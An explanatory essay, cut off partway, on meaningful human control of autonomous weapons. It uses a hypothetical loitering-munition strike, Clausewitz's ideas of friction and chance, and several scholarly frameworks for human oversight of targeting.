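# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and friction in war

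## Autonomous weapons, and what it means to control an attack

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much of the dispute over such weapons is about whether a person can control an attack whose exact target, time and place depend on what the weapon's sensors later detect. Many governments and campaign groups insist on meaningful human control, which means that people must have enough foresight, information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. States have argued over that demand for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews reported that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts the texts, a further mandate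 for 2027 and 2028. The conference left open whether the result will be legally binding.

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* began to appear in 1832, gave the classic explanation of why war departs from plans. He attributed it to what he called friction, the accumulated difficulties that separate real war from war on paper, and to chance, the accident and probability that no plan removes. People cite him in this debate because whoever activates an autonomous weapon acts on a forecast, and he gave reasons to expect forecasts in war to go wrong.

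### One attack, from the order to the impact

In a hypothetical case, an enemy unit has moved tracked air-defence vehicles into a valley, and a commander wants them destroyed before friendly aircraft fly through. The commander has a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it searches and then dives onto what it finds.

The commander first sets an area (the valley floor), a duration (two hours) and a target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, gives examples in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), including the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. At this stage the commander knows the weather and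 has last night's reconnaissance, the munition's test record and perhaps a report that the villagers have left. The commander can still shrink the area, shorten the window, tighten the profile, choose another weapon or call off the attack. Nobody knows yet which vehicle will match the profile, on which stretch of road or at which minute.

This is also the point at which the commander has to apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here:

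- Distinction: an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

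Lawyers disagree about when an attack of this kind starts. The ICRC says it starts when someone activates the weapon, because only people can make the legal assessments and the weapon, by definition, needs no human involvement after that. On this reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the munition might carry out, anywhere in the valley and at any time in the two hours, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

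After the launch, the commander's information starts to go out of date. Two hours is a realistic flight time, since the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, can stay up for as long as two and a half hours, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021). In that time a column of refugees can enter the valley, or the enemy crews can surrender. With a working radio link and a munition designed to take new orders, the commander can respond by moving the search area or recalling the weapon. If the designers left the link out, or the enemy jams it, no human can make any further decisions about the attack.

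During the search, software compares what the sensors detect with the target profile and classifies any match as a target. A match means only that something in the valley resembles the profile closely enough to pass a threshold, not that it is a lawful target. An armoured ambulance built on the same chassis might match, and so might a vehicle whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. A supervisor (the person who watches an autonomous weapon or reviews its proposals and may approve, refuse or stop an attack) could catch the error if the link carries a usable picture and leaves time to look at it. Without a link, the human does not know that a match has occurred. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, a policy adviser there, says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

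The strike follows, perhaps within seconds. A supervisor with a link to the munition may be able to break off the dive before impact. Afterwards, the commander may have to wait for another reconnaissance flight to learn what the munition hit. If it finds no match in the valley within the two hours, it should disable or destroy itself.

The commander therefore exercises most of the control in this attack at the start, through the three settings, which are only as good as the commander's prediction of the next two hours. The ICRC concludes that a commander can make the required assessment only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. It adds that these systems are less reliable in war than peacetime experience would suggest, because an enemy will hack, spoof and deceive them.

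The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reflects a similar worry. It requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the operator's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask for new input. The limits on time and area are fairly easy to meet, because a munition can carry a clock and a map. The requirement also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which are harder to meet. A munition that cannot recognise refugees cannot detect that the valley no longer matches what the commander had in mind.

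### Remote control, targeting support and autonomous attack

People tend to confuse three arrangements in public discussion. In the first, remote control, a distant operator watches a valley through a drone's camera, picks out a vehicle and fires at it. The picture may be poor, but the target, time and place are all settled when the operator decides to fire.

AI targeting support is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who formally decides on the attack. Armies already use such systems, and a later section describes several. In the valley, the software might search the reconnaissance images, mark four vehicles as probable air defences and put one at the top of the list. A person still formally makes the decision, but the definitions do not settle how much that person is actually deciding when they have little to go on beyond the list.

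The weapon itself selects and attacks targets only in the third arrangement. Both the Department of Defense and the ICRC define autonomous weapons by this feature, in nearly the same words. The loitering munition is therefore an autonomous weapon because of how the commander used it, and the same airframe could fall outside the definition if used differently. CFR's *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* points out that a loitering munition is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already designated.

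The Department of Defense calls that second kind of use semi-autonomous. Under its glossary, an operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. The attack would be semi-autonomous if the commander had sent the munition after the four vehicles seen last night, but an order to hit any vehicle of that type in the valley makes it autonomous.

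Semi-autonomous weapons are hard to distinguish from autonomous ones when homing missiles lock on only after launch. The directive treats these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the chosen targets in view. Nothing in the missile guarantees this. If the chosen column has driven on and another has taken its place, the missile may home in on the wrong one, and the crew will have used a semi-autonomous weapon to hit something that no one selected. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, says it is unclear whether the key verb, "select", means more than "detect".

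These definitions are also under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting over.

### Autonomy without machine learning

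An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence in the current sense. A fixed rule is enough, such as one that fires when a radar return crosses a speed threshold. Defense One (2021) gives the example of the Phalanx, a warship gun system that detects incoming missiles and fires on them automatically. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, which simple electronics can recognise. The ICRC also counts mines, which it calls unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Someone lays the mine, and a passing vehicle or person later sets it off. The US directive excludes mines from its scope, so the ICRC and the US count different weapons even though they agree on the wording of the definition.

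Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find no clear division in practice between the "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines that some writers try to separate. In that scheme, automatic machines respond mechanically, automated ones follow more complex rules, and autonomous ones learn. The division is unclear partly because a single weapon can be autonomous in one function and not in another. A guided munition, for example, may steer itself and time its own detonation while a person chooses the target. The choice of target is the function that matters for control. Machine learning can make that function harder to predict or explain, but a weapon without machine learning may still choose targets itself.

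The long service of these older systems, including a good record against incoming missiles at sea, is weak evidence that armies can manage autonomy where civilians may be present, as in a valley with a road through it. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians; many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and their toll on civilians led states to write treaties against them. In *Role of autonomous weapons in armed conflict*, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, warned that interest is shifting towards a wider range of targets, larger areas, longer durations and even cities.

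*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. Someone still chooses to launch the weapon, and the current dispute is about how much of the attack that choice covers.

### In the loop, on the loop, off the loop

The usual shorthand sorts weapons by a person's role in the cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human "off the loop" (or "out of the loop"), no one intervenes after activation.

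Officials use these labels. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

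That assurance is weaker than it seems, because the labels show whether a person has a place in the sequence but not what the person knows or how long they have to act. In 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado aircraft after the system mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot needed a human decision to launch, so its crew was in the loop. But according to E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, the crew lacked the information to doubt what the system showed them. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriots had been given too much autonomy. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation to the GGE acknowledged that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the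 use of force".

Supervision on the loop has the same weakness, which gets worse as the number of targets grows. The Russian S-400 air-defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and E-International Relations asks whether anyone could meaningfully supervise that. In a paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2019) treated supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off as absolute minimum requirements, but added that even timely intervention "is no panacea".

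The labels can also understate human control. Suppose a commander releases a munition with no radio link for ten minutes over a stretch of open sea that holds one enemy warship and nothing else. The commander is off the loop but knows almost exactly what will happen, and arguably has more control over the attack than the Patriot crew had over theirs.

Firlej and Taeihagh draw a more useful distinction between direct control, such as the power to override the machine, and indirect control, which rests on how far one can trust its performance. The US delegation leans towards indirect control, maintaining that people can exercise judgement through automation by building and testing the weapon well. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use. The valley example gives some support to both positions. How reliably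 the munition tells a tracked air-defence vehicle from a lorry depends on engineering that a commander cannot supply on the day. But the engineers could not have known who would be on the valley road that afternoon.

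## What Clausewitz meant by friction and chance

Commanders had to guess who would be on a road long before autonomous weapons existed, and Clausewitz built much of his theory around how often such guesses are wrong. The American defence analyst Barry Watts shows in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that Clausewitz developed his idea of friction gradually. His earliest known use of the word is in a letter of 29 September 1806, about two weeks before France crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. He used it quite narrowly, to describe how the opinions of Prussia's three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff were paralysing his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. By 1811 he had added chance events. In 1812 he sent the Prussian crown prince a list of eight causes of friction, including rumours, supply problems and armies never being as strong as they look on paper.

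*On War*, unfinished when Clausewitz died in 1831, brings all of this under one concept. Its best-known sentence on the subject is "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." This is from J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, which is free to read online. The Clausewitz Studies website calls Graham's translation long obsolete, names Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 version as the standard, and recommends the 1943 Jolles translation for accuracy.

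### Danger, exertion, bad information and friction

In Chapters 4 to 7 of Book I, Clausewitz discusses the difficulties one at a time. He starts with danger, by which he means the effect of the threat of death or mutilation on people's ability to think and act, from the private to the general. Exertion has much the same effect by exhausting them. He begins the chapter on information with everything an army knows about the enemy and quickly turns to how unreliable that knowledge is. Watts points out that unreliable reports lead to mistaken decisions, and that a commander who distrusts them may also lose the resolve to act at all.

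In chapter 7, Clausewitz explains friction through a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, it gets dark, and after these minor setbacks he is glad to reach the next station at all. Clausewitz says an army is worse off because it consists entirely of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Rain can also turn a battalion's three-hour march into eight hours and leave the cavalry stuck in heavy ground.

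Clausewitz uses "friction" in two senses and doesn't always say which he means. Danger, exertion and bad information are all sources of friction in the wide sense, while the narrow sense covers only the resistance inside one's own forces. Chance events, such as rain on a particular morning, constantly interact with friction, because accidents can disrupt an army full of small resistances at many points.

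The phrase "fog of war", usually attached to this part of the book, is only partly Clausewitz's. In chapter 7, fog is just weather that hides the enemy and stops a report from reaching the general. Elsewhere he does use it as an image for uncertainty. In Graham's translation, three-fourths of what a commander must reckon with lies hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty", a line that Garard quotes in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023). The German noun translated as "clouds" is *Nebel*, which means fog or mist. The set phrase seems to be later shorthand. According to Watts, American officers now tend to say "fog and friction" for the whole concept.

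Clausewitz thought that armies could reduce friction. A commander's iron will can overcome it, though he warns that this wears down the army along with the obstacles. Habit works better. Garard, a former US Marine Corps officer, describes his "lubricants" as long familiarity with war and drilled routine, which let soldiers act together when their senses and first impressions mislead them. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained, in a pencilled note in his copy of *On War*, that Clausewitz never thought of increasing the enemy's friction. Garard answers that friction is a condition of fighting, not something that one side can unleash on the other. That seems too strict, since she accepts that an adversary can create more danger and uncertainty, and the distinction makes little practical difference to the commander who faces them.

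### Chance, and why there is no rulebook

In the first chapter of Book I, Clausewitz defines war as "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale". The historian Alan Beyerchen, in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), notes that Clausewitz goes on to describe this duel as a wrestling match. Neither wrestler could hold most of his positions without the other's weight pushing back, so nobody could predict how the bout will go from a list of each man's intended moves.

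In the same chapter, Clausewitz compares war to a game of cards. Beyerchen finds the choice of cards over dice significant because a card player has to read the other players and judge when to take a risk, whereas a dice player can only work out the odds. Clausewitz then includes chance among the three tendencies of war that he calls a remarkable trinity. He associates violence and hatred mainly with the people, chance and probability mainly with the commander and the army, and the policy that war is supposed to serve with the government. He writes that a theory of war has to float among these tendencies like an object suspended between three magnets.

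Chapter 3 of Book I describes the kind of mind that can decide what to do when calculation cannot settle it. Clausewitz uses the French term *coup d'œil*, literally a glance, for the ability to see quickly a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long thought. The commander has to weigh a vast number of circumstances, mostly as probabilities. Clausewitz quotes Napoleon's remark that some of these decisions resemble problems fit for Newton or Euler, but the commander has no time to solve them that way. The chapter on friction describes a humbler version of the same skill, which Clausewitz calls tact of judgement. An experienced officer simply notices that a course of action will not suit the occasion, much as a person used to company knows what not to say. Clausewitz insists that nobody can learn this from theory.

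In Book II, chapter 2 of *On War*, Clausewitz rejects the attempts of some contemporaries to calculate success in war. One of them, the former Prussian officer Dietrich von Bülow, claimed in an 1804 book that an operation's success depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of the army's base to the objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Clausewitz's main objections, which Beyerchen quotes, are that such systems use fixed values when everything in war is uncertain, count only physical quantities although fear and morale affect every action, and treat one side's moves as if the other side were standing still.

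Clausewitz concluded that no one can build a model of war that commanders can rely on whenever they need it, but that theory can still educate them before the war starts. He compares the good theorist to a swimming master who teaches the strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who forgets they are meant for water.

### How small difficulties accumulate

A little arithmetic, which is not in Clausewitz, shows why an operation can fail without anybody doing badly. Suppose the attack on the valley needs twenty things to go right, from the reconnaissance aircraft taking off on time to someone entering the correct coordinates. Suppose also that each has a 98% chance of success and that none affects any other. The chance that all twenty succeed is then

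0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a third of such attacks go wrong somewhere. At 95% per step, the chance of complete success is only 36%. To make the whole plan 95% reliable, each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time, which is a lot to ask of tired people under fire.

Assuming that the steps are independent is optimistic. The traveller in Clausewitz's example reaches each station, but late and with worse horses, which makes the next stage harder. In the valley, a reconnaissance flight that leaves an hour late still counts as a success, but the analysts have an hour less to study the pictures, so they hurry. If each step lowers the next one's chance of success by half a percentage point (98%, then 97.5%, then 97% and so on), the plan succeeds about 24% of the time. Danger and exhaustion also affect all the steps at once, so a figure of 98% from a peacetime exercise will probably be too high for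 every one of them.

Dependence between steps can also raise the plan's chance of success. If the steps tended to succeed or fail together, and each still averaged 98% over many operations, the whole plan would succeed more than 67% of the time. The failures would be concentrated on a few very bad days, so whether this is an improvement depends on what happens on those days.

The calculation also overstates the chance of failure, because it counts any failed step as the failure of the plan. Armies keep reserves, repeat messages and improvise, so they can recover from a failed step. Clausewitz claims only that armies "fall short of the mark", which usually means that they arrive late or with too few troops, not that the operation collapses.

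### Beyerchen: war as a nonlinear system

Multiplying probabilities still treats war as a list of separate parts, and Beyerchen argues that this leaves out the nonlinearity Clausewitz saw in every war. In mathematics, a system is linear if its outputs are proportional to its inputs and the whole equals the sum of its parts. The first condition means that a small cause has a small effect, and the second means that an analyst can solve a problem piece by piece and add up the answers. A system that breaks either condition is nonlinear. Beyerchen argues that readers have found *On War* confusing because they expected a theory to be linear.

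Many passages in Clausewitz support this reading. He writes that tension between two states can be so great that a trivial quarrel sets off an explosion. He says that the effects of a victory grow faster than the size of the defeated army, because lost morale leads soldiers to desert and abandon weapons, and those losses lower morale further. He also says that the conduct of a war can change the political aims behind it.

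Beyerchen also considers what Clausewitz, who never defined chance, might have meant by it, using three meanings from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Chance can be the combined result of many small causes, as with coin tosses, and statistics handles that kind well. It can be a cause too small to notice that grows into a large effect. Or it can come from the way people divide up the world to study it, when parts treated as separate turn out to affect each other. Beyerchen finds the last two kinds throughout *On War*, and neither gives a commander reliable odds.

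The second of these meanings is the easiest to demonstrate. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), and repeat. There is no randomness anywhere in the rule. Yet two starting values that differ by one thousandth soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Steps taken | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
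| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

After ten steps one sequence is at about 0.04 and the other at about 0.62. A small gap roughly doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely adds only about three steps of useful prediction. This is an illustration rather than a model of war, since no quantity on a battlefield corresponds to x. Watts, who discusses the same family of equations, notes that if the 4 is replaced by a number below about 3.57, the sequence generally becomes predictable, settling on one value or cycling through a few.

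Watts also describes a computer experiment that comes closer to combat. James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, simulated a battle of attrition in which each side called up reinforcements or withdrew once the numbers crossed certain thresholds. They gave one side, Blue, 500 troops and varied the strength of the other, Red, from 700 to 1,800. Red won with as few as 884 troops and lost with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed repeatedly in between. The reversals generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, so that they no longer depended on how the battle was going. Because the simulation had no hidden facts or luck, its unpredictability came from decisions that responded to events, which is close to what Clausewitz says about interaction. The researchers warned, however, that it is too easy to presume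 a connection between mathematical chaos and the chaos of war.

That caution applies to Beyerchen as well. He claims only that Clausewitz understood war as a mixture of order and unpredictability, not that he anticipated chaos theory. But he partly relies on reading modern physics back into old metaphors. He emphasizes the three magnets because a pendulum swinging above three magnets is now a standard classroom demonstration of chaos, and he suggests that Clausewitz may have seen one. There is no evidence that Clausewitz did, and the passage makes sense as a warning against giving any one tendency too much weight. The passages on explosions, morale and reacting opponents are better evidence, and they are enough to support the practical conclusion that a slight error by the forecaster can make a forecast fail badly.

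### Watts: what technology cannot remove

After the Gulf War of 1991, some American officers and analysts predicted that sensors and computer networks would soon let a commander see everything on a battlefield. Watts wrote his study in reply, arguing that friction has three basic sources and that better equipment will not remove any of them.

People can take in and act on only so much, and less when frightened or tired. Watts's best evidence comes from air combat, where technology changed fast and analysts kept good records. Of the aircrews shot down on both sides in 112 air battles over Vietnam between December 1971 and January 1973, 81% either did not know they were under attack or found out too late to respond. Second World War pilots had estimated about the same share of unsuspecting victims. In the 1980s the US military ran more than 1,200 simulated engagements to test a new radar-guided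 missile that could hit aircraft beyond visual range. Pilots' awareness of their surroundings still affected the outcome more than any other factor. Watts also suggests that armies in continuous combat start to fall apart after about four days, in the American Civil War as in the Gulf. He bases this on only a couple of cases and grants that troops last longer if they get some sleep.

Watts takes the idea of dispersed information from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could ever gather everything buyers and sellers know, partly because some of that knowledge comes into existence only when a person faces a particular choice. Watts thinks the same is true in war. In February 1991 nobody could say whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening Kuwait again. In October 1994 Guard units with surviving tanks moved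 towards the border, which showed that it had not. A better satellite would not have settled the question in 1991, because the answer also depended on what Iraq later chose to do. Much of what soldiers know is also hard to put into words, such as how the rest of a crew will react in an emergency, so no one can load it into a database.

Every picture of a battle contains small errors, and because war is nonlinear, the fighting can magnify them. More data reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

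Watts accepts that technology makes a difference. He reports that American F-15 fighters with a new data link, which showed each pilot where everyone was and who was targeting whom, beat similar forces without it by at least four to one. In his view, the data link shifts friction from one side to the other, and the advantage lasts until the enemy gets one too. According to a notice of the Naval War College Review article *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, newer technologies, including autonomy, appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others.

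The weak point in Watts's case is his claim that friction will persist "more or less undiminished". He concedes that no general measure of friction exists, and without one it is hard to know whether the total has risen or fallen since 1806. He also reports the objection that the concept is too broad to be a precise tool. The objection is fair because almost any failure in war will count as friction after the event, though his division of friction into three sources partly answers it. His evidence does support the more modest claim that new equipment has repeatedly changed where friction occurs without yet eliminating it. The argument from human limits also assumes that people are doing the fighting, so it applies less directly to autonomous weapons than the arguments about information and nonlinearity do.

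### Three kinds of unpredictability

Clausewitz, Beyerchen and Watts divide the subject differently, but it helps to distinguish three reasons a commander's forecast can fail, because each calls for a different remedy.

One kind of uncertainty is ignorance of present facts. When the commander launches the loitering munition, a family that another reconnaissance flight might have found may already be sheltering in a barn on the valley floor. Sensors and networks are good at reducing this kind of uncertainty, although their users may receive more reports than they can sort. Beyerchen thinks that Clausewitz's fog is as much about distorted and excessive information as about missing information.

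Another source of uncertainty is an adversary who reacts. The enemy crews may hear the munition overhead and drive their vehicles in among some houses, or put out decoys that match the target profile. Reconnaissance could not have shown this beforehand, because the crews had not yet decided to do it, and they decided partly in response to the attack. Odds based on past operations may also be misleading, since an enemy who learns what the weapon looks for will change what it detects. A commander can try to think as the enemy would, keep the plan secret, or keep the ability to change it.

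The last is sensitivity to small differences, which can cause trouble even without a hidden family or a clever enemy. A lorry driver stops for five minutes to change a tyre and comes round the bend as the munition begins its dive. In principle this is ignorance as well, since someone who knew the exact state of the tyre and everything else could have predicted it. But one good look would find the family in the barn, while predicting the lorry would take precise knowledge of countless details, any of which might matter. The errors also grow with time, as they do in the table, so a forecast for the next ten minutes can be fairly good when one for the next two hours is close to worthless. Cutting the munition's search time may therefore help the commander more than a better camera would.

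## What meaningful human control requires

A commander who cannot predict what will happen in the valley over the next two hours can still limit the munition's search and learn how the weapon tends to go wrong. The dispute over meaningful human control is mostly about how much of this is enough, who has to do it, and whether they can do all of it before the launch.

### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

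Richard Moyes, the head of the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with him, tells its history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Moyes asked for this control "over individual attacks". By this he meant, among other things, adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the people who plan and carry it out.

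Moyes asked for human control over each attack, which pushes armies to limit the area and time in which an autonomous weapon operates, for example with a geofence, a software boundary that the weapon may not cross. If he had asked for control over a campaign instead, a general could have met the demand by approving the campaign once.

Moyes and Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for CCW delegates, start from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control at all. The other is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer display prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 arguably fell short on the second. The paper then lists four elements of control:

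- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Operators can find out why it acted as it did, and when it breaks it degrades gradually instead of failing catastrophically.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and there is some potential for timely intervention afterwards.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

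The timing element is less demanding than it appears. A person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, which could rule out a launch based on the previous night's reconnaissance. But later intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A munition that aborts its own dive could therefore satisfy that part of the requirement.

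Roff and Moyes are stricter about the unit of control. They require a new human order before a weapon goes on from one attack to the next, and a person must make a legal judgement about each attack. They concede that nobody has defined how large an attack can be. One attack may hit several targets, so it's unclear whether four vehicles struck over two hours at opposite ends of the valley make up one attack or four. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever the weapon can reach, and they want the requirement of control to prevent that. This is slightly circular, since the attack sets the scope of control and the requirement of control then limits the size of the attack. The circularity does little harm if both depend on whether the commander can still predict what will happen.

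*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2015 primer on the concept for the need for principles covering design and testing, use, and law. It also describes four elements that Ekelhof and Eklund, in separate reviews, found in existing definitions. Operators need training and clear information from the system. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they are looking at. Designers have to test the weapon until its behaviour is predictable and reliable. A framework of accountability has to cover the weapon's whole life, from first concept to retirement. These elements are close to the 2016 list, except that they include training and the intervention is expected to come from a person.

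### Tracking and tracing

These lists describe what people need to have control, but not how to tell whether anyone has it in a particular case. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, requires some person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

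The commander in the valley has a reason to strike because the air-defence vehicles threaten friendly aircraft. Refugees on the road, a surrendering crew or a cancelled flight would each be a reason not to. The munition responds only to a match with the target profile inside the set area and time. Such a match usually coincides with a reason to strike, but when a crew climbs out with raised hands, the reason disappears and the vehicle still matches the profile. The munition attacks anyway and so fails the tracking test.

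Better vehicle recognition would not help, because a munition that never confused a lorry with a missile launcher would still hit the surrendering crew. If a supervisor noticed the raised hands and broke off the dive, the weapon and supervisor together would pass a test that the weapon alone fails. The commander could also choose circumstances in which reasons to call off an attack rarely arise, as in the ten-minute search for a lone warship at sea. Friction affects these remedies differently, because jamming can cut off the supervisor but can't lengthen a short search.

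Tracing can fail even when the munition behaves well. Suppose the unit received it last week with a thin manual. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but does not know that an armoured ambulance on the same chassis would match the target profile. An engineer at the manufacturer knows this but has never heard of the valley and thinks the army is responsible. The test requires one person who both understands the munition and accepts responsibility for the attack. Training the commander would solve this problem but would not help the surrendering crew, so an attack can pass either test while failing the other.

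Neither test sets a threshold for how much can change between a weapon's release and its impact. A bullet can't respond to reasons after it leaves the barrel, but hardly anyone objects, because so little can change before it lands. Roff makes a related point in her history for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, from slings to nuclear weapons. The munition differs from the bullet because more can change during its flight.

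### Three roles and five levels

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles that people must play in controlling autonomous weapons, based on what those weapons threaten. A person must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. A person must be accountable, so that legal responsibility can be attributed if the weapon does something unlawful. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

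Engineering can reduce the need for a human fail-safe, the first role, by making malfunctions rarer. But on this view, even if a munition never malfunctioned, a person would still have to make the decision to kill, which is the third role. That role rests on an argument about human dignity that many people reject, and anyone who rejects it can accept more autonomy than Amoroso and Tamburrini do.

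They then grade the ways of dividing the work between people and software, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Division of work | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The commander picks out a vehicle on a drone's video feed |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Software marks four vehicles and the commander chooses one |
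| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The munition finds a vehicle and waits for permission to dive |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The munition dives unless the supervisor stops it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within the mission set at activation | The munition dives and nobody intervenes |

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose level 1 or 2 as the default, with exceptions that states could agree on as "if-then" rules based on the mission, its location and how the system works. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people have already chosen in planning, since someone only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 is also their minimum for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians,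 because a person can then check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, machine learning and swarming are all reasons for level 1 or 2, since they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

The munition in the valley would clearly fail these rules because it loiters, attacks occupied vehicles, and has a road through its search area. The attack on the warship is harder to classify. It is nominally at level 5, but the commander has in effect already picked out the only ship there, so it arguably belongs at level 1. The levels are therefore less distinct than they appear in the table, and an attack's level depends partly on how precisely the order describes the target.

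At least one air force has objected to this kind of autonomy in its own weapon. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its missiles so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

Even a high level on this scale can provide little meaningful control if the human in the loop approves by reflex, so Amoroso and Tamburrini add conditions on training and design. The system should present its information in a form that a person can understand, and it should show why it proposes a target. They conceded in 2019 that both were hard to achieve with machine-learning systems.

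### Decisions made before the launch

Each of the five levels describes the moment when someone or something selects a target for attack. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, thinks that this is the wrong place to start. She attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, and she describes a NATO process with six phases:

1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives.
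2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank what remains.
3. Planners match each target with a suitable weapon or other means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

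An autonomous weapon enters in phase 5, by which time people may have been making decisions for months. In Ekelhof's example, striking the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a fire that endangers people nearby and permanently ruins the plant, so planners may choose non-lethal means instead. They make that choice long before anyone launches anything. Some of her interviewees attributed 85 to 90% of targeting to intelligence work, though she does not vouch for the figure.

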